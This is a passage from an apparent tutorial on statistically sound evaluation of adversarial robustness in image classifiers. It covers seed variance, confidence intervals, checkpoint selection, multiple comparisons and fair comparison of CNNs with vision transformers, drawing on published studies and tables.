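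In the five runs on the uneven CIFAR-100, the order by clean accuracy is the reverse of the order by robust accuracy. The run with the highest clean accuracy, 46.59%, has the lowest PGD accuracy, 22.12%, and the run with the lowest clean accuracy, 46.01%, has the highest PGD accuracy, 22.52%. If the two orders were unrelated, five runs would show a perfect reversal less than 1% of the time. Some of the spread may therefore come from runs stopping at different points of a trade-off between the two accuracies, so a report should give both for every run.

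The spread between runs can be large. The two TRADES networks that differed only in their training seed scored 20.3% and 10.4% under AutoAttack. Their mean, about 15%, is not close to either score, and a reader who saw only the mean would not know that. Listing the score of every run avoids this problem and takes little space.

### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation $s$ measures how far a single training run typically lies from the mean. The standard error, $s/\sqrt S$ for $S$ runs, measures the uncertainty of the mean. For the five runs of ordinary adversarial training, the standard deviation is 0.182 points and the standard error is 0.081 points. More runs would shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation.

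Someone who plans to train one network needs the standard deviation, while someone comparing two training methods needs the standard errors. With only five runs, the estimate of $s$ is uncertain, so a 95% interval for the mean extends 2.78 standard errors on either side, based on the t-distribution, instead of 1.96. This gives ±0.23 points.

ADR's advantage of 2.3 points is 23 times the standard error of the difference, so random variation between training runs cannot explain it. The paper also claims that ADR is more stable, citing its lower standard deviation. Five runs per method are too few to support this claim, because two methods with the same true standard deviation would produce sample standard deviations that differ by at least this ratio about half the time.

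A plain "± 0.2" could mean a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a 95% interval, so the evaluator has to specify which. The paper on sparse attacks calls the same figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another. If 0.7 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.84. The paper concludes that its gains exceed the fluctuation between seeds. This is convincing for the gap between 65.5% and 61.2%, but with three runs per method, the gap between 63.0% and 62.1% could be due to chance.

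### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer who chooses the checkpoint with the best score on the test images inflates that score. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally robust, and any two of them disagree on 7% of 1,000 test images. The best of the 20 will then score, on average, about 1.1 points above its true accuracy. The developer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on separate validation images and running only that checkpoint on the test images.

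The same problem arises when a developer trains several networks and publishes the best. Networks trained from different seeds differ in actual robustness as well as in luck on the test images, and both can raise the best score. Testing the chosen network on new images removes the advantage due to luck but keeps the real difference.

### Large differences in certified robustness

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports much larger differences between training runs. Le and Cao trained ten small ResNets on MNIST and ten to detect frost in NASA photographs of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. They gave a verifier up to five minutes per image to prove each network robust on its first 100 test images.

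Le and Cao also divided the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks with the most proofs in one half also had the most in the other. These are some of their results:

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Mean share of images with a proof | Standard deviation over ten networks | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
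| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The best and worst MNIST networks were as much as 83 points apart. Le and Cao compare these spreads with the largest gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points and are all given without confidence intervals. They conclude that such gains are unconvincing. However, they used ordinary training for their own networks, and networks trained for certification may vary less from seed to seed.

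They also emphasise that clean accuracy varied by only 0.06 points on MNIST. This contrast arises partly because they stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, which made the clean accuracies almost equal.

The MNIST results come from a very steep part of the curve, where the mean falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in budget between 0.006 and 0.008. A network whose distances are only 14% (0.001) above average would gain about 30 points at a budget of 0.007. The spread would have looked much smaller if Le and Cao had compared mean distances.

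The second test set gives different results for the two datasets. On MNIST, a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. The Mars results were much less consistent, and Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new images. A simpler explanation is that the Mars networks hardly differ. With 50 images, chance can produce a standard deviation of up to 7 points, which is about as large as the whole spread between networks at most budgets. The correlation of 0.31 is also very uncertain, because with ten networks its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

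The size of these variations probably doesn't carry over to robust accuracy under attack. An image that the verifier can't prove robust may still have no error within the budget, and two equally robust networks can differ in how much a verifier can prove about them in five minutes. Attacking the same 20 networks would show how much of the spread comes from real differences in robustness. The adversarially trained networks in the earlier table varied by less than a point. But the TRADES example shows that large differences can occur under attack too, so the advice to train several networks still applies.

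### Combining images and training runs

Five networks tested on the same 1,000 images give 5,000 results, but these are not independent trials, because an image that is hard for one network is usually hard for the others. For example, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that in MNIST networks trained with five seeds per training type, the length of adversarial changes varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed.

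The variance of the mean robust accuracy $\bar p$ has three parts:

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NS}.
$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ measures how much the images differ in difficulty, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ how much the trained networks differ in overall robustness, and $\sigma_{\text{rest}}$ the remaining variation in how particular networks handle particular images. More training runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the images. If each of the five networks keeps about 50% accuracy and any two disagree on 7% of the images, the 95% interval for their mean is about ±2.9 points. The interval for a single network is ±3.1 points, while the binomial formula gives ±1.4 points if it treats all 5,000 results as independent trials.

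A two-level bootstrap takes account of both the images and the training runs. To compare architectures A and B with five networks each, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Combine all attacks on each network by the worst case per image.
2. Draw five networks of each architecture with replacement.
3. Draw 1,000 images with replacement, and use the same drawn images for all the networks.
4. Average the robust accuracies within each architecture and record the difference.
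5. Repeat the draws 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Attack runs are not a separate resampling level, because resampling and averaging them would repeat the mistake of crediting a network for a failed attack.

Bootstrap confidence intervals are unreliable with few training runs. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran each of eight reinforcement learning algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 tasks to approximate the true scores, then checked how often bootstrap intervals from small samples missed them. Depending on how they weighted the tasks, they needed about 10 to 100 runs per algorithm and task to bring the miss rate down to its intended level.

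Classifier training may need fewer runs because its scores usually vary less, but five runs still provide little information about rare good or bad results. For the five runs of ordinary adversarial training, a bootstrap would give an interval of roughly ±0.14 points for the mean, compared with ±0.23 from the t-distribution. When variation between training runs contributes much of the uncertainty, the evaluator should use the wider t-interval or train more networks.

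### Many comparisons and uncertain ranks

A leaderboard with 20 classifiers allows 190 pairwise comparisons. If all 20 were equally robust, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce nine or ten significant differences on average. A simple correction based on Boole's inequality, which Jordan and colleagues also use, is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 190 comparisons the threshold becomes 0.026%, and the 2% result for classifiers A and B is no longer significant. An evaluator who names a single comparison before seeing the results needs no correction.

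Jordan and colleagues measure uncertainty about first place by counting the algorithms whose intervals overlap the leader's. This count is easy to read, but it overstates the uncertainty when classifiers are tested on the same images. A's interval runs from 49.4% to 55.6% and B's from 47.4% to 53.6%, so they overlap heavily even though the paired comparison favours A.

An evaluator can also compute intervals for ranks by resampling the images, ranking all classifiers on each sample, and recording the range that contains 95% of each classifier's ranks. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, did this for a benchmark that ranks 52 networks by error consistency. Error consistency measures how often a network and a person are right and wrong on the same images, after correcting for chance agreement.

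Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with 10,000 resampled ones and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.88. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so on average about 94% of pairs kept their order and 6% switched. They interpret the result as an 88% chance that a pair keeps its order, which slightly understates the ranking's stability.

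The top of a ranking can be much less certain than such an average suggests. On Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely networks resemble the brain, Klein and colleagues found that any of the top ten networks by error consistency could be the second-best. They had to use a simulation to estimate the uncertainty intervals for the ranks, because nobody had stored the networks' answers to individual images. Robust accuracy may give more stable ranks, since error consistency is a noisy measure, but an evaluator can check this only with the results for every image.

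### Errors that no interval covers

All these intervals describe how the measured accuracy would vary with other images or networks. They do not account for errors that the attack missed. A larger test set narrows the interval around the measured accuracy, which may still be too high because of those missed errors.

The MeanSparse network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, with a 95% interval from 74.4% to 76.1%. The better attack reduced it to 73.10%, well outside that interval. Repeating AutoAttack with new seeds would probably not have revealed the overestimate, because the same kinds of search tend to miss the same errors. Similarly, RobustBench lists 62.76% for the first network in Croce and colleagues' repetition of AutoAttack. None of their four runs could have been that low, given their mean of 62.82% and small spread, so another attack probably found a few more errors.

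A paired comparison doesn't remove this uncertainty. The interval for A's lead over B runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. But if the attack missed errors on 30 of the 1,000 images for A and on none for B, B is actually ahead by one point. The difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

Without a certified lower bound, the evaluator should report the statistical interval separately from the warning about missed errors, because the measured results can't be used to calculate by how many points those errors would change the score.

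### A model results line

A complete entry for one architecture, with invented numbers, could look like this:

> On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255, architecture A has a mean robust accuracy of 52.6% over five training runs (52.4, 52.5, 52.6, 52.7 and 52.8; standard deviation 0.16 points). The 95% interval for the mean is 51.6% to 53.6%, from a two-level bootstrap over training runs and 10,000 test images. We chose each checkpoint on 1,000 separate validation images. We counted an image as broken if any of three AutoAttack runs broke it; scored separately, the three runs gave mean accuracies of 52.61% to 52.63%. A's mean is 1.7 points higher than architecture B's (paired 95% interval 1.2 to 2.2), which is the only comparison we planned in advance. A ranks second of 20 architectures, and the 95% interval for its rank is first to fourth. All accuracies are upper bounds,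 and the intervals do not cover errors that AutoAttack missed. Results for every image and network are available for download.

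## Comparing architectures fairly

Each early layer of a convolutional network (CNN) combines only neighbouring pixels, whereas attention in a vision transformer can link distant patches of the image in the first block.

People compare the two designs for different reasons. A company buying a classifier for its upload filter needs to know which released model is more robust, and it can find out by attacking the candidates. It doesn't need to know what causes any difference. A developer deciding what to train next needs to know whether the architecture is the cause. Attacks on released models can't show this, because the models also differ in size, training data and training method.

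Four ImageNet classifiers that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared with human observers illustrate the problem. All four came from adversarial training with three-step PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and the accuracies are for the same 1,000 images:

| Model | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
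|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The transformer ViT-B/16 scores 7.5 points higher than ResNet-101, a CNN, but 10.4 points lower than ConvNeXt-L, also a CNN. In both pairs, the higher-scoring model has about twice as many parameters, and ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule than the other models. Swin-L, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-L are a closer match, with almost the same size and similar schedules. Swin-L leads by 22 images, which is significant only if the two models disagree on fewer than about 125 images. A buyer can reasonably choose Swin-L, but the comparison gives a developer little evidence about transformers in general.

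### What to match or vary

The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, but it is a poor guide to how much computation the model needs. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania point to two versions of one transformer, ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16. The models have 307 and 305 million parameters, but they need about 15 and 61 billion operations per image. ViT-L/16 uses patches half as wide, so it has four times as many to process. An evaluator should report both parameters and operations, and match models on whichever one limits the application.

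Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a classifier that is more accurate on unaltered images starts with an advantage. Matching two architectures on clean accuracy before adversarial training is not enough, because the training can change their clean accuracy by different amounts. Bunzel compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with ordinary networks of the same architecture, and the change in clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Matching after training removes some of the effect under study, because clean accuracy is partly a result of the architecture. Scoring only the images that both networks label correctly does not solve the problem, because it changes the test set.

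**Training data.** Both networks should be trained on the same images, including any pretraining or synthetic images. Pinto and colleagues criticise an earlier study for comparing CNNs trained only on the usual ImageNet with transformers pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. Data also matters for adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) notes that 50 million additional images had helped sustain the robustness records on CIFAR-10.

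Augmentation, which means altering the training images (for example by distorting them), can affect robustness as much as any difference between architectures. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) attacked two ordinarily trained ImageNet networks with textured patches. ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and the small transformer DeiT-S kept 47.7%. When they retrained ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one image into another, it kept 49.1%.

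When architectures are compared after adversarial training, the norm, budget, loss and number of attack steps should be the same for each. Training may still be harder for one architecture than another, because the same few steps may find stronger adversarial images on it. The choice of loss can also favour one architecture. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports that convolutional networks gained more from replacing ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, while attention-based networks performed similarly with either loss.

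An $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0 allows 2.0 brightness steps per value at 224 by 224 pixels but only 1.2 at 384 by 384, so two networks attacked at different input sizes would face different tests. The evaluator can avoid this by applying the change to the same stored image for both networks and treating any resizing as part of the classifier.

**Tuning effort.** If two architectures are equally robust and their scores vary between recipes with a standard deviation of one point, a developer who tries 20 recipes on one and 5 on the other, then reports the best score for each, will find the first about 0.7 points ahead on average. Equal effort can mean equal trials or equal computation, and these differ when one network is slower to train. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* allotted computation rather than a fixed number of trials, so slower networks may have had fewer attempts.

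### Why everything cannot match at once

Holding one property constant across architectures often changes another. In one comparison, Bai and colleagues trained several networks for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) without adversarial training, then tested them on hard-to-classify photographs (ImageNet-A) and on images with common corruptions.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | Mean corruption error |
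|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 79.9% | 19.2% | 42.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 78.1% | 8.8% | 50.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 80.2% | 17.6% | 45.8% |

Against a ResNet of similar size, DeiT-S scores 10.4 points higher on ImageNet-A, but it is also 1.8 points more accurate on clean images. Against a ResNet with similar clean accuracy, which is twice as large, its lead on ImageNet-A shrinks to 1.6 points. Both comparisons are legitimate. Matching size is more useful to readers with limited memory, while matching clean accuracy is more useful to those who have already settled on an accuracy.

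The training recipe creates a harder conflict. Write $R(a,t)$ for the robust accuracy of architecture $a$ after training with recipe $t$. A comparison of architectures A and B can use one shared recipe or the best recipe for each:

$$
\Delta_{\text{shared}}(t)=R(A,t)-R(B,t),\qquad
\Delta_{\text{best}}=\max_t R(A,t)-\max_t R(B,t).
$$

Bai and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, then attacked both with 100 steps of PGD at a perturbation limit of 4/255. ResNet-50 is usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and DeiT-S with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight.

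| Training | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet's usual recipe for both | 32.3% | 31.9% |
| AdamW for both | training collapsed | 40.3% |
| Each with its own recipe | 32.3% | 40.3% |

The first row suggests a tie, the second a complete failure of the CNN and the third a transformer lead of eight points. Training both models with the same recipe isolates the effect of architecture, but only for that recipe, and the choice of recipe may determine which model wins. Pinto and colleagues object that matching the training as closely as possible can put either architecture at a disadvantage. Using the best recipe for each avoids this, but any difference then reflects both architecture and recipe, and depends on how hard the developers searched for good recipes.

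Tuning had already affected these results. DeiT-S trained with its own recipe at first reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Bai and colleagues raised this to about 44% by gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten epochs. They describe no comparable adjustment for ResNet-50 with AdamW.

To identify the cause of a difference in robustness, a study should therefore test both architectures under both recipes. If the same architecture is more robust each time, the recipe probably doesn't explain the difference. If the result changes, then which architecture is more robust depends on the recipe.

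### The dispute from 2021 to 2023

Bai and colleagues describe two studies from early 2021 that favoured transformers. Shao and colleagues suggested that convolutions may reduce adversarial robustness. Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported that transformers pretrained on enough data handled corruptions and other unusual images much better than CNNs did. Bai and colleagues object that such comparisons commonly set ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) against ViT-B (about 86 million), and that the models were also trained differently. The 2026 review *In Transformer We Trust?* also calls many of the early comparisons unfair.

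Bai and colleagues chose DeiT-S and ResNet-50 because they are close in size and, after 100 epochs of ordinary training, almost equal in clean accuracy (76.8% and 76.9%). Under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 17.8%. At the usual budget of 4/255, both fell to zero, so comparing them there required adversarial training.

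After adversarial training DeiT-S was well ahead, but one change to ResNet-50 closed the gap. Each neuron in a network passes its result through an activation function. ResNets normally use ReLU, $\max(x,0)$, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Transformers normally use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 and tested the networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

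| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Under AutoAttack the last two networks differ by five images. Bai and colleagues carried over only the activation function from the transformer to the ResNet, although the result is often cited as one of matched training. The transformer's optimiser and strong augmentation made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse or become unstable. The activation function is arguably part of the architecture. If it is, the experiment shows that one architectural detail unrelated to attention can account for the whole nine-point gap, not that architecture is irrelevant. Bai and colleagues also report only one figure per network,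 with no spread over training seeds.

For unusual images, however, Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50. They varied ResNet-50's optimiser, schedule and augmentation, and the best combination reached 6.3% accuracy on ImageNet-A and a mean corruption error of 52.3%, against 12.2% and 48.0% for DeiT-S. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs did not close the gap either. A hybrid that fed a small ResNet's activations into a small transformer did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A but worse than DeiT-S. They conclude that this kind of robustness comes from the transformer architecture itself.

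The ImageNet-A figures only weakly support that conclusion, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which puts any ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. The corruption results are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

In 2022, Pinto and colleagues challenged the conclusion with stronger CNNs. They argued that Bai and colleagues had weakened DeiT by shortening its training, and that ResNet-50 was an outdated representative of CNNs. They used released models, each with its standard recipe, that had been through pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Their CNNs included ConvNeXt, which borrows several design features from transformers but has no attention. These are the accuracies of two pairs of similar size:

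| Model | Parameters | Clean images | ImageNet-A | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | 85.5% | 52.6% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 87 million | 84.7% | 49.7% | 45.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 million | 86.3% | 58.2% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 195 million | 85.8% | 59.5% | 48.9% |

The CNN wins three of the four comparisons on unusual images, by at most 3.6 points. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner overall, including in tests of whether the models' confidence was justified. *In Transformer We Trust?* attributes transformers' large advantage on ImageNet-A to attention, citing accuracies of 28.1% for transformers and 6.5% for comparable BiT networks, a family of ResNets. ConvNeXt-B reaches 52.6% without attention, which makes that explanation doubtful.

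Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention leads a network to better features. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Both kinds of network learned to use the digit. Nearly all kept over 99% accuracy when paired with a random photograph, but fell to about chance with a random digit. ViT-L/16 was a slight exception, with 95.7% accuracy for random photographs and 52.8% for random digits.

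This study tested classifiers on unusual photographs and drawings and used no adversarial attacks, so it does not contradict Bai and colleagues' findings about such attacks.

### Twenty architectures under one recipe

A year later, Liu, Tang and colleagues widened the comparison from one pair of architectures to 20 in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255, all with AdamW, the same augmentation and 100 epochs. They then attacked each network in three norms, with budgets of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, 1.5 in $\ell_2$ and 40 in $\ell_1$.

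| Architecture | Type | Clean | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, $\ell_2$ | PGD, $\ell_1$ | Worst case per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | transformer | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| ViT | transformer | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | neither | 62.9% | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| VGG | CNN | 84.3% | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| ResNet | CNN | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
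| CvT | transformer with convolutions | 73.8% | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

CNNs were more robust to the kind of attack used in training, while many transformers were more robust to attacks in the other two norms and in the worst case. Liu and colleagues suggest that CNNs overfit to the training attack. They attribute the transformers' advantage to attention layers, which tend to have more weights close to zero, and support this with a theoretical bound on how well such networks generalise.

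Liu and colleagues' own experiments suggest that attention plays a smaller part. CoAtNet is a hybrid whose four stages can each use attention or convolution. Its worst-case accuracy was 30.3% with attention in the last three stages and 27.6% with convolutions throughout, which is still 13 points above ResNet. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, also beat every CNN in the study. Liu and colleagues also pushed ResNet's weights towards zero during training, but its worst-case accuracy rose by only about two points.

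Patch size had a much larger effect. The table shows PVTv2's results with patches four pixels wide. With single-pixel patches, its clean accuracy rose to 87.5% and its AutoAttack accuracy to 46.6%, both close to ResNet's, while its worst-case accuracy fell to 21.1%. Its worst-case lead over ResNet shrank from 19 points to 7 once the two had similar clean accuracy. Much of the original gap may reflect how finely each network processes the image, which a developer can change without removing attention.

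Model size probably doesn't explain the remainder. Liu and colleagues could not match the sizes of all 20 networks without making some training runs collapse, but they compared pairs of similar size. ViT, with 9.8 million parameters, had a worst-case accuracy 17 points higher than ResNeXt, a CNN with 9.1 million. On ImageNet, though, ViT's lead over ResNet was smaller, at 24.8% to 20.1%.

The ranking for common corruptions was different again. After adversarial training, ResNet scored 79.2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ViT 71.9% and PVTv2 69.1%. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, some transformers and hybrids came out ahead.

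### Results since 2025

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* tuned settings separately for each combination of network, loss and adaptation method instead of using a shared recipe. It adapted 40 pretrained networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, to each of six small datasets, including flowers, aircraft and satellite images. Training used $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255, and the tests covered clean images, AutoAttack in three norms and common corruptions.

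When the researchers retrained all the weights for 50 epochs, a convolutional network came first on each of the six datasets. A ConvNeXt trained with TRADES did best overall, averaging 66% over all datasets and tests. Two versions of the hybrid CoAtNet came next, at about 63%. Among the small networks, hybrids did best.

This reverses the ranking from Liu and colleagues' worst case. The newer study used larger images, pretrained networks, modern CNNs and separate tuning, which could explain the difference. The choice of metric could also explain it, because the newer ranking is based on average results, whereas one weak norm is enough to lower a worst-case score. The networks were pretrained on different data, so even this large study compares combinations of architecture and pretraining. Its results are good guidance for adapting an existing network to a small dataset, but weaker evidence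 about whether architecture causes the differences in robustness.

CNNs also lead the public rankings for small images. In April 2026, the top two entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard were based on WideResNet-94-16, and the top two on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard were based on WideResNet-70-16. But the WideResNet-94-16 network had trained on 300 million synthetic images and the WideResNet-70-16 network on 50 million. The leaderboards cannot show whether a transformer with the same data and computation would have done as well. On ImageNet, a transformer was the strongest of the four models that Reznik and colleagues tested.

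New training methods also keep changing how vision transformers compare with CNNs. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 paper with better training strategies for vision transformers and a 2024 paper whose method made them more robust than CNNs. It describes the comparisons so far as largely empirical, with little analysis of how attention affects adversarial training. A method that improves one architecture shows what that architecture can achieve, but it isn't evidence of which is better until someone has put similar effort into the other.

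### Why the same attack may not be equally strong

Comparing two networks under an identical attack can be unfair, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and the bound may be tighter for one network than for the other. In Bai and colleagues' figures, DeiT-S led the ReLU version of ResNet-50 by 5.3 points after five steps of PGD, 8.1 after a hundred and 9.1 under AutoAttack. The short attack missed more errors on the ResNet and so understated the gap. The difference between DeiT-S and the GELU version stayed below 0.1 points throughout.

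A weak attack can also change how architectures rank. In Liu and colleagues' study, WideResNet was the most robust of the 20 networks against $\ell_\infty$ PGD but third against AutoAttack.

Liu and colleagues used only PGD for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and their $\ell_1$ figures look too high. PVTv2 kept 46.1% accuracy at a budget of 40, while no $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 classifier in Scionis and colleagues' tests kept more than 15.4% at a budget of 12. The comparison is indirect because the networks were different, but a gap this large suggests that PGD missed many errors. PVTv2's $\ell_1$ advantage over ResNet may be partly specific to PGD. A stronger $\ell_1$ attack could bring the worst-case accuracy of all 20 networks close to zero.

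Small changes to an architecture can have the same effect, as MeanSparse did on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-70-16 has 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack with the MeanSparse add-on and 42.67% without it. Under the best known attacks, the order reverses, with 42.25% accuracy with the add-on and 42.66% without it.

Attention gives an attacker a target that CNNs don't have. Gu and colleagues use this to explain why DeiT-small, the same design as DeiT-S, was more robust than ResNet50 to naturally corrupted patches but less robust to adversarial ones. Attention can largely ignore a naturally corrupted patch, but an attacker can design a patch that draws attention to itself. Each of their patches also exactly covered one of the patches into which DeiT-small divides the image. An evaluator could shift the adversarial patch by half its width to see how much this alignment contributes.

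Patch-Fool, a 2022 attack designed for vision transformers, uses attention values to choose an influential patch, then optimises the patch's pixels to cause an error and attract more attention. In its developers' tests, transformers were more vulnerable to it than CNNs. But an attack built around attention suits networks that have it, so a fair comparison would also need an attack designed for CNNs with similar effort. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that transformers also lose more accuracy than ResNets when an attacker shifts the phase of the wave patterns that make up an image.

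Attacks can be tuned until their altered images are equally degraded according to a measure such as LPIPS. This makes the images comparable for a viewer, much as a shared perturbation budget does, but it does not show how close each attack came to the worst image available. If one attack found 95% of the existing errors and another found 80%, that gap would remain even with equally degraded images.

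Evaluators can compare two networks more fairly by keeping the threat model the same and letting the attacks differ. They strengthen the attack on each network until further effort stops lowering its accuracy, and test each with at least one attack designed for its architecture. Publishing the accuracy gap after each stage lets readers see whether it is still changing.

### Why transferred examples are unfair

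Attacking one network and testing both on the resulting images saves computation, but it almost always favours the network that was not attacked. The attack follows the first network's gradients and stops when that network misclassifies the image, which the second network may still classify correctly. *In Transformer We Trust?* notes that a single perturbation is unlikely to fool both a transformer and a CNN, and that an ensemble of the two can therefore resist black-box attacks much better.

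Suppose two networks are equally robust, and an evaluator tests each on images made by attacking one of them:

| Images made by attacking | Accuracy of the CNN | Accuracy of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| the CNN | 36% | 58% |
| the transformer | 57% | 36% |

Robust accuracy comes from the diagonal, where each network is tested on an attack made against it. The other two figures measure how well the attacks transfer, which matters if a real attacker has to work with a substitute network. The first row alone makes the transformer look 22 points more robust because it compares a diagonal figure with a transfer figure.

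Transferred images are still useful as an additional attack. If an image made to fool the transformer stays within the budget and also fools the CNN, the CNN has made a real error, and the evaluator should count it.

### A design for one pair

Suppose a developer is choosing between ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, and Swin-T, a transformer, for the next ImageNet classifier. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* puts both in its group of networks with 25 to 30 million parameters, and they need similar amounts of computation. The developer trains both from random weights, using only ImageNet's usual training images at 224 by 224 pixels and three-step PGD with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255.

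The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Search for a good recipe for each architecture, with 20 trials and the same total computation for each. Choose by robust accuracy on 5,000 images held out from training.
2. Train both architectures with both recipes, using five seeds for each of the four combinations.
3. Train a modified Swin-T with convolutions in place of attention, using Swin-T's recipe and five more seeds. This brings the total to 25 networks.
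4. Run AutoAttack on the same 5,000 test images for every network. Then add longer targeted attacks, an attack on Swin-T's attention, an attack on ConvNeXt-T's hidden layers and the images transferred from the other architecture. Stop when further attacks change neither result by more than 0.1 points.
5. Report clean accuracy, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and corruptions in separate columns, without combining them into one score.

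Before starting, the developer names the comparison that matters most, here each architecture with its own recipe, and decides that a difference of less than one point is too small to matter. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | ConvNeXt-T's recipe | Swin-T's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.0% | 46.5% |
| Swin-T | 45.0% | 49.0% |
| Swin-T without attention | not trained | 47.2% |

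Suppose every difference has a paired 95% interval of ±0.9 points that accounts for variation across both images and seeds. When each network uses its own recipe, Swin-T leads ConvNeXt-T by 1.0 point, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.9. Swin-T is probably ahead, but perhaps by too little to matter. It leads by 2.5 points when both networks use its recipe, and trails by 3.0 when both use ConvNeXt-T's. A study that used only one of these shared recipes would have found a clear winner, but a different one depending on the recipe.

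The last row isolates the effect of attention. Swin-T loses 1.8 points without it (interval 0.9 to 2.7), so attention helps this network under this recipe. This doesn't show that attention would help ConvNeXt-T or that it explains Swin-T's lead, because the two designs also differ in other ways.

Other results would support other conclusions:

| Result | What the developer may conclude |
|---|---|
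| Swin-T leads by well over a point with its own recipe and with both shared ones | Swin-T is more robust at this size, on this data and in this threat model, and neither recipe explains the lead |
| The interval for the main comparison lies entirely between −1 and 1 | The architectures are equally robust for practical purposes, so cost or clean accuracy can decide |
| The interval runs from −1.5 to 2.5 | The experiment has not settled the question, and more seeds or images are needed |
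| Swin-T leads under AutoAttack but not after the additional attacks | AutoAttack had missed more errors on Swin-T |
| Swin-T leads in $\ell_\infty$ and trails in $\ell_2$ | The choice depends on which changes attackers can make |

None of these results justifies a general claim about transformers. In Liu and colleagues' study, worst-case accuracy ranged from 12% to 25% for the CNNs and from 9% to 34% for the networks with attention. The best and worst of the 20 architectures were both transformers, so a general claim would need many pairs, chosen before anyone had seen their scores.
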